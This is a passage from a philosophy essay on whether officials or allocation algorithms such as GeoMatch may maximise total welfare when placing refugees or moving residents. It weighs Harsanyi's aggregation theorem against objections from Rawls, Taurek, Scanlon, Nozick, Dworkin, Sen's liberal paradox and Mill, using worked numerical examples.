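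Harsanyi also assumed that moral judgements about prospects follow the same theory. His last premise, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Ex-Ante Pareto, is that a prospect is morally at least as good as another if it is at least as good for everyone, and morally better if it is also better for someone. These premises imply that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

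Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with an example about sharing fruit, which works as well with places to live. Ann's placement has utility a for her, and Bob's has utility b for him. On the moral scale, 0 means both get their worst place and 1 means both get their best. Let w be the moral value of Ann getting her best place and Bob his worst, and v the value of the reverse.

1. Suppose Bob is in his worst place. Ann's placement is as good for her as a chance a of her best place and otherwise her worst. Bob does equally badly either way, so the two prospects are morally equal. The gamble has a chance a of an outcome worth w and otherwise yields 0, so Ann's placement is worth a × w. In the same way, Bob's placement is worth b × v when Ann is in her worst place.
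2. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both people their placements and tails sends both to their worst places. In the other, heads gives only Ann her placement and tails gives only Bob his. Each person has an even chance of their placement in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good.
3. Let x be the moral value of giving both people their placements. The first toss is worth 0.5x and the other is worth 0.5aw + 0.5bv. Therefore x = aw + bv.

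The sum of people's welfare follows from the rules of probability, and no step in the argument assumes that one person's welfare can be added to another's. This surprised people who thought of the sum as a crude habit of economists.

The second step is the easiest for an egalitarian to reject. The first toss leaves Ann and Bob both well placed or both badly placed, while the other always leaves one of them ahead. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first toss, even though each person has the same chances in both. Harsanyi would reply that the first toss is no better for Ann or for Bob, because he wanted moral judgements to depend only on what is good for individuals.

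So far the weights could be anything, including 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob. To make them equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Harsanyi thought impartial preferences already implied equal weights. A forum post, *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, quotes his claim that rational impartial preferences must rank societies by the average of everyone's utilities.

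He reached the same result with a second argument, in which an observer has an equal chance of being anyone affected. In the case of the compelled move, which affects eleven people, she would have ten chances in eleven of gaining 0.4 points and one in eleven of losing 3. On average she would gain about 0.09 points, so she would choose the move if she cared only about her average welfare.

### Utility and welfare

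Amartya Sen's objection to the theorem concerns that last condition. The utilities that Harsanyi added up represent how people should rank gambles, and they may not rise in proportion to welfare. Suppose utility is the square root of welfare. Someone with 5 points of welfare has a utility of about 2.24, while an even chance of 0 or 10 points has an average utility of only 1.58. She should therefore refuse the gamble, although her average welfare would be the same. For the same reason, two people with 5 points each have a larger sum of utilities than one with 10 and one with 0.

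The theorem therefore links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If it is reasonable for people to be cautious with their own welfare, a government that accepts Harsanyi's premises must favour the worse off. It can maximise the plain sum of welfare only if a gamble is as good for a person as getting its average welfare for certain. The philosopher John Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis and finds it implausible at first sight, since it implies that playing double or quits with all one's welfare is as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality force everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality looks like the least arbitrary choice. This is weak support for a policy that might make someone lose her home.

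Another defence is that welfare has no natural unit, so equal steps can be defined as those that people should treat as equal in gambles. Adding up welfare then follows, but the units are set by gambles rather than by survey scores. The British WELLBY treats a rise in life satisfaction from 2 to 4 as equal to one from 6 to 8. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up such scores only if people should also be indifferent between a guaranteed score of 5 and an even chance of 2 or 8. Mongin (1994) restated the theorem in a more general framework and argued that this answers at least one of Sen's main objections, though he thought several questions of interpretation remained open.

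The theorem also holds only if everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that it applies to risk, where the odds are given, but doesn't extend to uncertainty, where people must form their own beliefs. Two families might both want to move to a mining town, one because it expects the mine to expand and the other because it expects the mine to close and rents to fall. Their agreement is poor evidence that the move would be good for both, because at least one forecast must be wrong. An allocation algorithm avoids the disagreement by using one model's probabilities for everyone, but people may then disagree with how it ranks their own prospects.

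### Goodin's argument about officials

Robert Goodin offers a more practical defence. Critics have long complained that utilitarians are cold and calculating and ignore personal loyalties. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), Goodin largely accepts that these are faults in dealing with friends and family, but argues that they are virtues in an official. A civil servant shouldn't favour people she likes, and it would be irresponsible of her to ignore the consequences of her actions. Nor should she impose a burdensome practice that does nobody any good, however noble it seems to her. In *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility* (1998), he extends these duties to citizens when they vote.

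Much of Goodin's case depends on how little officials know about individuals. His example is a law requiring seat belts, which prevents more deaths than it causes, although a few people will die trapped in burning cars when they would otherwise have been thrown clear. Officials cannot identify those people in advance, so the best they can do is choose the rule with the best overall result. Income support also forces officials to weigh gains against losses. Goodin cites American estimates that it reduced the supply of labour by 4.8 per cent and poverty by 75 per cent. He leaves open whether the reduction in poverty justifies the loss of labour, but he thinks that listing the effects and weighing them is plainly the right method.

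He also answers the gruesome cases philosophers use against utilitarianism, such as killing one patient to provide organs for several others. Governments act through lasting policies that people come to know about. If hospitals regularly killed patients for their organs, everyone would fear being next, and the fear would outweigh the benefit. A utilitarian government would therefore adopt general rules and mostly keep to them, even when breaking one would do more good in a particular case.

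Goodin's argument is strong for laws that apply to everyone but weaker for a system that places individuals. Tools like GeoMatch produce a separate forecast for each person in each place. The forecasts may be poor, but an official who has them can no longer claim to have no idea who is likely to lose. Public fear of harsh treatment also does little to protect a small group when other people don't expect to be treated the same way. Most citizens know that the state won't assign them to a canton, so a harsh placement rule for refugees won't make them fear for their own homes.

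### Society as a single person

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made the best-known objection to maximising total welfare, which is that it ignores the separateness of persons. People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later. A student might choose a year of hard training that lowers her welfare by 3 points because it will raise her welfare by 0.4 points in each of the next ten years. She comes out 1 point ahead, and she receives the benefits herself. Rawls argued that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were stages in one life. The compelled move has the same arithmetic as the student's training, but the woman who moves bears the entire loss and the gains go to ten other people.

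Harsanyi's observer seems open to it, since she considers eleven lives as possible futures of her own. Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be, but he didn't let them assume an equal chance of being anyone. So he thought they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position. They might well refuse a rule that permits the compelled move, because any of them could turn out to be the woman.

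Goodin replies that utilitarians do treat each person as a separate source of value, because they start from each person's own welfare. He concedes that the boundaries between people disappear when the figures are added. He argues that this does little harm in practice, because people are broadly alike and an extra pound or room does more for someone who has little than for someone who has plenty. Maximising the sum therefore tends to spread resources fairly evenly and creates a strong presumption against exploiting anyone. But this doesn't help the woman in the example, because her loss and the others' gains are measured in points of welfare. The figures already include any difference in how much people benefit from a resource, and the total still favours moving her.

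A better reply is that refusing to add up gains and losses can also sacrifice people. If the official leaves the woman where she is, ten others go without a benefit, and they are separate persons too. Every tax and every new road leaves somebody worse off, so if separateness ruled out all such losses, a government could hardly act. The objection is more plausible as the claim that a loss to one person must be justified to her, and that a larger total benefit to others isn't always enough.

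Compensation would provide one. If the ten people's gains could be turned into money or housing for her, the ten could make up her whole loss with three-quarters of what they gained, and everyone would end up at least as well off as before. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The compelled move might pass that test and still leave the woman with her loss.

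### A coin toss between equal claims

The economist Peter Diamond (1967) raised a different objection to Harsanyi's theorem. When two people have equal claims to something only one can have, such as the last flat in a town, an official can name one of them or toss a coin. Total welfare is the same either way, because one person gets the flat. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a chance.

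Other welfare functions don't avoid the problem if the official applies them to final outcomes. For example, the minimum welfare is 0 whoever gets the flat. She could apply the minimum to people's chances instead, so that the toss scores 0.5 and naming someone scores 0. But this breaks independence, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. If one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both shouldn't change which is better. In Diamond's case, the axioms imply that if it is equally good to give the flat to either person, tossing a coin can't be better than naming one.

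In a 1975 reply, Harsanyi argued that society's choices should be at least as rational as those of its members, so the axiom applies to both. He added that giving moral value to randomness itself would lead to very strange policies. Suppose the official can toss a coin for a slightly damaged flat worth 0.95 or award an undamaged one worth 1 to a person of her choice. If tossing the coin has enough value in itself, she should choose the toss, even though whoever wins will get a worse flat than the one she could have awarded.

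That reply works against valuing randomness for its own sake, but Diamond's case is more about how the loser fares. Someone who loses a fair toss had the same chance as the winner, while someone the official passes over had no chance. If being passed over is itself a harm, the official can subtract it from the loser's welfare, and the toss then has the larger total. This preserves the goal of maximising total welfare, but the measure of welfare must then include how the choice was made, and no survey score or employment record includes that.

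Exact ties will be rare in a system that predicts employment to several decimal places. An optimiser would give the flat to someone with a predicted gain of 0.301 rather than someone with 0.300, even if its forecasts are usually wrong by far more than 0.001. Diamond's argument applies just as well to these near-ties, since such a small difference gives neither person a better claim.

### Whether small benefits add up

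The compelled move has a larger total only because ten small gains together outweigh one large loss. Some philosophers deny that gains to different people add up in this way. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, described someone with a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. Taurek argued that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Someone else who owned it could therefore give it to David, provided that she had no special obligation to the strangers. David can answer the claim that five deaths are worse than one by asking for whom they are worse, since each of the five would lose only their own life.

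If the owner of the drug had no favourites, Taurek would toss a coin to give all six people an even chance of survival, and he would do the same if there were fifty people on one side. He thought suffering doesn't add up across people either, since many people's mild headaches never give anyone a migraine. In the compelled move, none of the ten could reasonably ask the woman to give up 3 points so that he could gain 0.4, and Taurek would say that ten such requests are no more reasonable than one.

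Most philosophers reject this conclusion. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) questioned the step from what David may do to what someone else may do, using a choice between saving one stranger's life and another's arm. Even if the second stranger may save his own arm instead of the first stranger's life, it doesn't follow that a bystander may save the arm instead of the life. One difference is that the second stranger would lose his arm by saving the life, while the bystander, like an official, would lose nothing. Sanders (1988) argued in *Why the numbers should sometimes count* that numbers are always relevant and may sometimes be decisive. Cohen (2014) argued in *Don't Count on Taurek* that ignoring them leads to inconsistent choices. A more moderate view, from *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, is that numbers count but fairness can outweigh them when the groups are nearly equal in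 size, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001.

Taurek treated public resources differently. He imagined a volcanic island with most people at the north end, a few in the south, and one coastguard ship. The captain may have a duty to go north, because the islanders could have agreed in advance to save the greater number. Suppose there are 90 people in the north and 10 in the south. An islander who didn't know where she would be when the volcano erupted would have a 90 per cent chance of rescue under that policy and a 50 per cent chance under a coin toss.

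But people who already live in the south know that the policy would leave them behind, so Taurek thought it couldn't show equal concern for everyone. Refugee placement raises the same difficulty. A refugee who knew nothing about herself might prefer GeoMatch to a lottery, but refugees know their age, nationality and language, which its models use. If older people regularly lost under the algorithm, they would be in the same position as the islanders in the south.

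Comparing losses one person at a time can also require an official to repeat the same changes forever. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) describes three people, Tom, Dick and Harriet, with welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3. In an alternative outcome they have 3, 1 and 2. Only the people have changed places, so the two outcomes seem equally good. But the change gives Tom 2 points and takes only 1 from each of the others, so a rule that always favours the person with most at stake would require it. A similar change would then give Dick 2 points, and another would do the same for Harriet and return everyone to where they started.

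T. M. Scanlon wanted to avoid both Taurek's coin toss and unlimited addition. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he described Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, while waiting until it ends would leave him in pain for an hour. Scanlon thought the station must rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because justification is owed to individuals rather than to the audience as a group, and no single viewer has a complaint comparable to Jones's. On this view, the official may not force the woman to move, no matter how many people would each gain 0.4.

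Scanlon wanted numbers to count when losses are equal. If we can save either one person or two others, the claim of one of the two balances the claim of the person alone, and the second person's claim breaks the tie. If a coin toss decided instead, the second person could complain that her presence made no difference. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, examines her own and Scanlon's versions of this argument, along with Michael Otsuka's criticism of them. Otsuka objected that the second person's claim breaks the tie only when considered together with the first person's, which looks like adding the claims after all.

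The main difficulty for Scanlon's approach comes from losses that are serious but unequal. If only one-to-one comparisons matter, a rescuer must save one person from death rather than a thousand from paralysis. Scanlon saw this problem and suggested that a lesser harm might still count against a greater one if it was serious enough.

Alex Voorhoeve developed that idea in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). His view, a form of limited aggregation, is that a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it, and that claims that count can be added together. Saving many people from being permanently bedridden can therefore outweigh saving one from death, but preventing very minor harms cannot, however many people would suffer them. The view explains common reactions to both cases, but someone has to decide how strong a claim must be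 to count.

Limited aggregation also makes it hard to rank three or more options. Suppose a ministry can afford only one of these programmes, and counts a claim only if it is at least a quarter as large as the strongest competing claim.

| Programme | People helped | Loss prevented for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 9 points | 9 |
| Y | 10 | 3 points | 30 |
| Z | 100 | 1 point | 100 |

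In a choice between X and Y, the ministry should choose Y, and between Y and Z it should choose Z. But between X and Z it should choose X, because a loss of 1 point is too small to count against a loss of 9. If all three are available, the claims under Z no longer count and the ministry should choose Y. If X then becomes impossible, it should switch from Y to Z, even though it would not have chosen X. Voorhoeve accepts that rankings can depend on the available options, because whether a claim counts depends on what it competes with. This is an obstacle for an allocation algorithm, because optimisers give each assignment a score, and no fixed set of scores can place Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z.

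### Priority to the worse off

The priority view still adds up gains in welfare, but gives a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is. Derek Parfit named and popularised it in the 1990s, though economists and philosophers had discussed it earlier. It differs from a concern for equality because the weight depends on how badly off someone is in absolute terms, not on how far she is behind others. Making rich people poorer without helping anyone might increase equality, but it would not be an improvement under the priority view.

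A simple version adds the square roots of people's welfare. If welfare is simply added up, the compelled move is an improvement once eight people gain 0.4 points each, however well off anyone was to begin with. With square roots, the number of people who must gain depends on how well off the person who loses was before the move.

| Woman's welfare | Other people's welfare | Her weighted loss | Weighted gain of ten people | Gainers needed to outweigh her loss |
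|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 6 to 6.4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 13 |
| 5 to 2 | 5 to 5.4 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 10 |
| 9 to 6 | 4 to 4.4 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 6 |

If the woman is already badly off, ten people's gains no longer justify the move. This answers the part of Rawls's complaint about making the poor worse off to benefit the comfortable. It would also discourage a ministry from concentrating losses on refugees who already have little.

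But thirteen gainers would still be enough. A steeper curve would raise the number, perhaps to hundreds, but as long as each gain has some fixed weight and the weights add up, enough small gains will outweigh her loss. Only absolute priority for the worst-off person, as in maximin, prevents this, and it protects her only if she is or would become that person.

The priority view may also miss what is special about trade-offs between people. Suppose an official is choosing for one woman, and the choice affects nobody else. She can have 4.5 points of welfare for certain, or an even chance of 1 or 9, which averages 5. If she cares only about her average welfare, the gamble is better for her. But an official who scores welfare by its square root would refuse the gamble, because it averages only 2 while the certain option scores 2.12. Otsuka and Voorhoeve objected in 2009 that the view applies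 the same weights to one person's possible futures as to different people's lives, which is close to the mistake Rawls accused utilitarians of making. A defender can reply that the official has a reason to prevent very bad lives even when the person herself would take the risk, but that reason does not depend on persons being separate.

The priority view protects a well-off person less than the plain sum does. In the last row of the table, the woman falls from 9 to 6, and six gainers are enough to justify moving her under the priority view, compared with eight under the plain sum. She would still be better off than any of them, so she can't object on the grounds of concern for the worse off. If forcing her out of her home is still wrong, it must be because of the compulsion itself.

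## Rights and personal choice as limits on the total

Suppose a reliable model predicts that the compelled move would raise the woman's life satisfaction from 6 to 7 and affect nobody else. The move would count as an improvement under the sum, the product and the priority view. Officials would not be sacrificing her for other people, but she could still object that where she lives is for her to decide.

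An objection to being forced to bear a loss differs from an objection to how gains and losses are distributed. Compensation, or giving more weight to the worse off, can answer the objection about distribution but not the one about force. Consent removes the force without changing the distribution. If someone volunteers to lose 3 welfare points so that ten other people gain 0.4 each, she still bears the whole loss, but nobody has compelled her.

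A utilitarian might reply that a better measure of welfare would include the value of choosing for oneself, so she wouldn't be better off at 7. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave some support to the idea that welfare is more than good feelings. He imagined a machine that could supply any experience a person wanted, and expected most people to refuse to spend their lives in it. Lecture notes from Pomona College describe the example as a challenge to the view that only pleasure and pain make things good or bad. But if being forced counts only as a loss of welfare, a bigger gain can outweigh it. If compulsion lowers her welfare by 2 points, the official may not move her for a gain of 1 but may for a gain of 3.

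### Side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick treated rights as side constraints rather than goals. A side constraint limits what anyone may do to a person, even when breaching it would produce more good. Suppose a mob threatens to drive five families out of a district unless the council evicts one unpopular family. A council whose goal is to minimise forced moves would evict the family. A council bound by a side constraint may not, although it should use every permissible means to stop the mob.

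This can seem perverse, because a council that cares about forced moves should prefer fewer of them. Nozick replies that persons are separate. Evicting the family would use it as a means of protecting the other five, and its members have only their own lives to lead. Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to his thought, explains that the constraints protect people's capacity to form an overall plan for their lives and act on it. Someone who has decided to live near her sister and open a bakery has such a plan, and a ministry that relocates her to raise total welfare replaces it with its own.

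Richard Arneson objects in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) that Nozick draws too strong a conclusion from the fact that people have their own lives to lead. This fact is a reason not to use people for others' benefit, but it doesn't show that no benefit could ever be large enough to justify doing so.

Nozick's theory also protects much more than homes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that a legitimate state only protects the rights of life, liberty, property and contract. Such a state couldn't tax people to build social housing or resettle refugees, so it would have very little to allocate. Anyone who wants both a constraint against compelled moves and public housing needs a reason to protect homes more strictly than incomes.

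It also isn't always clear when a placement breaches the constraint. A state that offers a refugee a flat in one town hasn't forced her to move there. Whether she is compelled depends mostly on what happens if she refuses or leaves. A side constraint could permit GeoMatch's recommendations but forbid the state to keep people in the recommended cantons. Withdrawing support if she leaves is a harder case when she has no other income, because she is free to go but can't afford to.

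### Rights as trumps

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called rights "trumps" over whatever goal a government uses to justify its decisions. On this view, officials wrong someone by violating her rights, even when they correctly believe that the community as a whole would be better off. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), he argues that even utilitarians need such rights, because the total they want to maximise can include people's wishes about how others should live and what others should get.

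In his example, many people in a community adore a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If the government counts their disappointment whenever she gets only an ordinary share, she will receive more than other people, although the rules formally treat everyone alike. Counting hostility can also change what people receive. Suppose a refugee family would gain 6 points of welfare in a small town and 2 in a city. In the town, 500 residents dislike foreigners, and each would lose 0.01 points if the family moved in, a combined loss of 5 points. The net gain in the town is then 1 point, so an optimiser sends the family to the city.

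A utilitarian can say that he counts only the residents' unhappiness and doesn't endorse their reasons for it. Dworkin thinks this leads to a contradiction. Utilitarianism is attractive because it gives everyone's preferences equal weight, so it must reject as unjust the view that some people should count for less. It can't also require officials to try to satisfy that view. Dworkin would therefore give each person a right not to receive less because others think they deserve less or care less about them.

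The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring the wishes of Sarah's admirers fails to treat them as equals. Dworkin replied that an admirer's preference about Sarah adds to his preferences about his own life, whereas voting for Sarah would use up his only vote. The extra preference gives him more influence on the total, and ignoring it leaves him with as much influence as anyone else.

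The distinction is hard to apply to a welfare index. A resident who reports a life satisfaction of 6 instead of 7 doesn't say why, so an algorithm trained on such answers could learn that newcomers lower satisfaction without learning whether the cause was prejudice or a crowded school. *Preference*, an entry in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, notes that critics doubt whether preferences about one's own life can be clearly separated from preferences about other people's. Dworkin accepts that motives are often mixed. In such cases he would allow a restriction only if it does no serious damage to the people it affects, even by their own judgement. Barring a family from a town would usually fail that test.

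Dworkin's argument about hostile preferences wouldn't protect the woman in the original compelled move if the ten others gain something ordinary, such as shorter waits at a clinic, because none of them wishes her ill or thinks she matters less. He also asks whether invading one person's fundamental interests for minor gains to many others treats people as equals, but the argument about hostile preferences doesn't settle that.

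Hart also thought it a mistake to base such rights on equality. If the wrong in banning one religion were unequal treatment, a tyrant could correct it by banning every religion. A government that assigned homes to everyone, ministers included, would likewise treat people equally and still deprive them all of a choice. Dworkin answered that a tyrant who banned all religion among devout people would be wicked or insane, and that critics don't need rights to condemn a policy with no plausible justification. That reply doesn't cover a government that assigns everyone a home to maximise happiness, because many people find that justification plausible. Hart's view that the wrong is a loss of liberty better explains the objection to assigning homes.

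### Sen's liberal paradox

Even people who wish each other well can have preferences that set personal choice against the general good. Amartya Sen, whose objection to Harsanyi's theorem concerned the meaning of utility, proved this with a short argument about rankings. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered any method that turns individuals' rankings of outcomes into a social ranking from which a government can always pick a best option. He showed that no such method can meet these conditions together:

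- It works for every possible set of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it ranks that outcome higher (the weak Pareto principle).
- At least two people each decide the ranking of at least one pair of outcomes, such as two that differ only in a personal matter (minimal liberalism).

Paula and Luis are a sister and brother whose father lives alone in a distant town. A ministry is ranking three outcomes: Paula moves there (x), Luis moves there (y), or nobody moves (z). Paula would rather hire a carer than have anyone move, but she would rather go herself than see Luis give up his career. Luis thinks their father would be happiest with Paula, but he would rather go himself than leave their father alone. Paula's ranking is therefore z, x, y, and Luis's is x, y, z.

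1. Outcomes x and z differ only in whether Paula moves. She decides between them, so z ranks above x.
2. Outcomes y and z differ only in whether Luis moves. He decides between them, so y ranks above z.
3. Both of them prefer x to y, so x ranks above y.

The result is a circle in which x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, so somebody has a complaint whichever outcome the ministry chooses.

| Outcome | What is wrong with it |
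|---|---|
| x: Paula moves | Paula wants to stay where she is |
| y: Luis moves | Both would prefer Paula to move |
| z: nobody moves | Luis wants to go |

Suppose a welfare index gives Paula 10 points for z, 6 for x and 2 for y, and gives Luis 9 for x, 7 for y and 1 for z. The totals are 15 for x, 9 for y and 11 for z, so an optimiser picks x and moves Paula against her will. Other scores could give z the highest total, which would stop Luis from going. No scores that fit the two rankings could give y the highest total, because both people are better off under x than under y. Yet y is the outcome if each person decides for themselves whether to move.

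Sen's third condition is very weak, since it gives only two people a say over one pair of outcomes each. In a lecture on the theorem, Geist (2009) also sets out the proof for pairs that share no outcome, so the circle doesn't depend on Paula and Luis having z in common. Personal choice doesn't always conflict with the general good. If Luis preferred to stay at home, nobody would move and there would be no circle. But a government can't promise in advance both to respect a few personal decisions and to follow every unanimous preference.

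### Ways out of the paradox

One way out is to give up the single consistent ranking. Geist describes a rule that chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, and picks x when all three are available. Under this rule, Paula could refuse to move if Luis's move weren't an option, but she would have to move if it were. A stricter version bars any outcome that loses one of the three comparisons, which rules out all three. As with limited aggregation, an optimiser's scores can't reproduce a circular ranking.

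Another way to avoid the paradox is to assume that such preferences never occur, which is hard to justify when an ordinary family can have them. Christian List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that a version of the paradox also affects the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and that the standard solutions of this kind aren't easily available there. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has extended the theorem to people who describe and understand the same events differently, so allowing for different perspectives doesn't remove the conflict either.

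The government could instead ignore meddlesome wishes, much as Dworkin proposes. Sen suggested that a person who respects others' liberty might ask society not to count any of her preferences that conflict with other people's choices about their own lives. If Paula did this, her preference for x over y would no longer count, so the siblings' agreement on it would not count either, and the ranking would be y, z, x. Luis would move, although both of them would still prefer Paula to. Calling Paula's preference meddling is also unkind, since she is worried about her brother's career.

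The economists Hillinger and Lapham preferred a narrower idea of liberty, with no general presumption in favour of free choices that affect other people's welfare. In a reply to them, Sen (1971) called this liberalism an "empty box", because it defends a person's freedom only as long as nobody objects. It would protect especially little freedom in housing, where anyone who takes a flat leaves one fewer for somebody else.

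Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people could waive their rights. Paula can foresee that if she stays, Luis will go, which is her worst outcome. If she gives up her claim to stay, she moves and Luis stays instead. This works well if she makes the decision herself, but if the ministry calculates that she ought to waive her right and moves her on that basis, it has overridden that right. Waivers also reward bluffing. If Luis would rather stay at home than move, he can pretend that he is ready to go and so get Paula to move, when otherwise nobody would have.

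Nozick held that people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and that social choice concerns what is left. He rejected the idea that a right settles how society ranks two outcomes. Later economists developed his view into models in which a right is the freedom to choose among certain actions. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, report that versions of the paradox return in these models too. Paula still stays and Luis still goes, though both would be better off if Paula had gone. Someone who holds Nozick's view has to accept that free choices sometimes leave everyone worse off in their own judgement.

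Gotoh and colleagues also discuss a proposal by the economist Michael Farrell to treat outcomes that differ only in someone's private affairs as equivalent for society. All three of the siblings' outcomes would then be equivalent, so the ministry would have nothing to rank. But Farrell admitted that people would still have to decide politically what counts as private.

In examples from Gotoh and colleagues, each person can choose a red or blue shirt whatever others wear, but Ann can marry Edwin only if he proposes. Staying in one's home is more like choosing a shirt, while moving to a popular town is more like marriage, because it depends on someone else leaving a vacancy. A government can therefore give everyone a right to refuse a move, but it can't give everyone a right to the same twenty flats.

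### Why homes and jobs get special protection

A person can usually replace money that the state takes in tax. A home is harder to replace, because much of its value comes from what is nearby, such as a grandmother who looks after the children or a doctor who knows a patient's history. These attachments grow over the years, and a family that moves can't take them along. Two people can therefore give the same score on a survey even though one has lost more, since someone may eventually be just as satisfied in a new town without having recovered anything she left behind.

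Most of a person's other plans also depend on their home and job. Someone the state moves 300 kilometres away may have to give up a course, a relationship and a half-built business at once. Occupation also matters because it takes up much of the day and often requires years of training. Sending a state employee to a distant post is easier to justify if she accepted some risk of this when she took the job and can realistically resign.

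A planner also knows much less about people than they know about themselves. The Swiss models don't even include a refugee's occupation. Officials could collect more data, but people may not want to tell a ministry about a failing marriage or a fear of a former neighbour, and some discover what matters to them only when they have to choose. Better data would weaken this reason for letting people choose, but not the reason based on their attachments and plans.

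These reasons are stronger against moving a settled resident than against choosing the first town for a newcomer, who may know nobody there. But the newcomer's claim to stay grows as she makes friends and finds work. A system that moved people again whenever the forecasts changed would be much harder to defend than one that placed each person once.

### Whether people choose badly

A paternalist accepts that homes matter but replies that people are bad at choosing them. People may misjudge how they will feel in a new place, or settle for little because they have never had more. Sen himself raises the second worry. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, a commentary from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, explains his view that oppressive conditions, such as unequal relations between men and women in a household, can lead people to accept their lot and expect less. A woman who says she is content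 to stay with a controlling husband may be sincere, but her answer may still be a poor guide to her interests.

Even so, officials can offer her money and a safe flat elsewhere, then ask again, instead of forcing her to move. Forcing her would only transfer control of her life from her husband to a ministry. If her low expectations came from a lack of options, the new ones may change her answer.

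There is also no good evidence yet that an algorithm chooses better than the people it places. The Swiss trial compared GeoMatch only with a random draw, so it can't show whether the refugees would have done better or worse by choosing for themselves. People may have aims that the model leaves out. The medical students, for example, knowingly gave up some happiness for a more prestigious hospital. Adaptation can mislead a planner as easily as a resident, because if someone gets used to a town she was forced to live in, a later survey will make the placement look right.

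John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a narrow justification for interfering with a person's choices. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the risk, the decision is normally his. On this view, a housing office should tell people about a town's high rents and scarce jobs, and might let them try living there before they commit. It shouldn't send them elsewhere merely because they are willing to accept those drawbacks.

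If an optimiser could accurately predict how satisfied each person would be in every town, it would no longer make mistakes through ignorance, and a paternalist who cares only about satisfaction would let it decide where people live. Mill would still object, because he thought that people develop judgement and character by making choices, and that there is value in living in one's own way. Whether these reasons are enough to reject the optimiser's choice depends on whether the aim is for people's lives to go well or for people to run their own lives.

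### Rules that protect welfare in the long run

Mill defended liberty without appealing to any right independent of welfare. He argued that people learn how to live by trying different things, and that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it usually interferes wrongly. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he called security the most vital of all interests, because nobody can plan a life, or enjoy much beyond the present moment, if someone stronger may take everything away at any time. He defined a right as a claim that society ought to protect because protecting it is very useful.

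In an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, R. M. Hare explained how a utilitarian could take rights seriously without recalculating each time. He argued that people should ordinarily follow firm principles, including respect for rights, because they lack time and information and tend to favour themselves. They should think critically and aim for the best overall result when they choose those principles or when principles conflict. An official brought up this way wouldn't force the woman to move even if his own figures favoured it, because he would know how often such figures are wrong.

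Suppose a justified move adds 1 point to total welfare and a mistaken one subtracts 3. If officials are right 60 per cent of the time, each move they order lowers the total by an average of 0.6 points (0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6). They can't tell which of their decisions are mistaken, so a complete ban does more good than letting them decide case by case. A ban also removes the temptation to call a convenient move exceptional.

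But this argument gets weaker as forecasts improve. Above 75 per cent accuracy the moves raise total welfare, and at 95 per cent each adds 0.8 points on average. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no bias, who would need no everyday principles and could work out the best act each time. By his own account, his defence of rights doesn't restrain a perfectly informed optimiser. He would say that no such optimiser exists, and his defence does work against today's software. GeoMatch's models, for example, kept predicting gains during the pandemic that didn't appear.

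Dworkin thinks the general weakness of such defences is that they give reasons that depend on circumstances for convictions that people hold regardless of them. Few opponents of forced relocation would change their minds on hearing that the error rate had fallen below a quarter. A utilitarian can answer that strong convictions may be useful, because officials with weak ones would abandon a good rule too easily. Dworkin accepts that this could explain why people hold the convictions, but denies that it justifies them. *A Traditional View of Utility and Rights* describes a conventional case against deriving basic rights from utility, which begins with the point that the concepts of pleasure, happiness and welfare don't include people's dignity or autonomy.

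Mill's point about security identifies a harm that a simple forecast of each move would miss. If officials in a city of 100,000 people order 1,000 moves a year, and each move adds 1 point to total welfare, the moves add 1,000 points. But if every resident loses 0.05 points from the fear of being moved next, the fear removes 5,000 points, and the policy lowers total welfare by 4,000. A well-informed optimiser would include the fear in its calculations and drop this policy.

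The optimiser would then search for a version that frightens fewer people. Suppose the law exempts everyone except 5,000 tenants of social housing, who now face a much higher risk. Even if each tenant's fear is three times as great, at 0.15 points, the total loss is only 750 points, and the policy produces a net gain of 250. Counting insecurity as a loss protected the city as a whole, but it also favours putting all the risk on a small group.

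### Counting violations as part of the outcome

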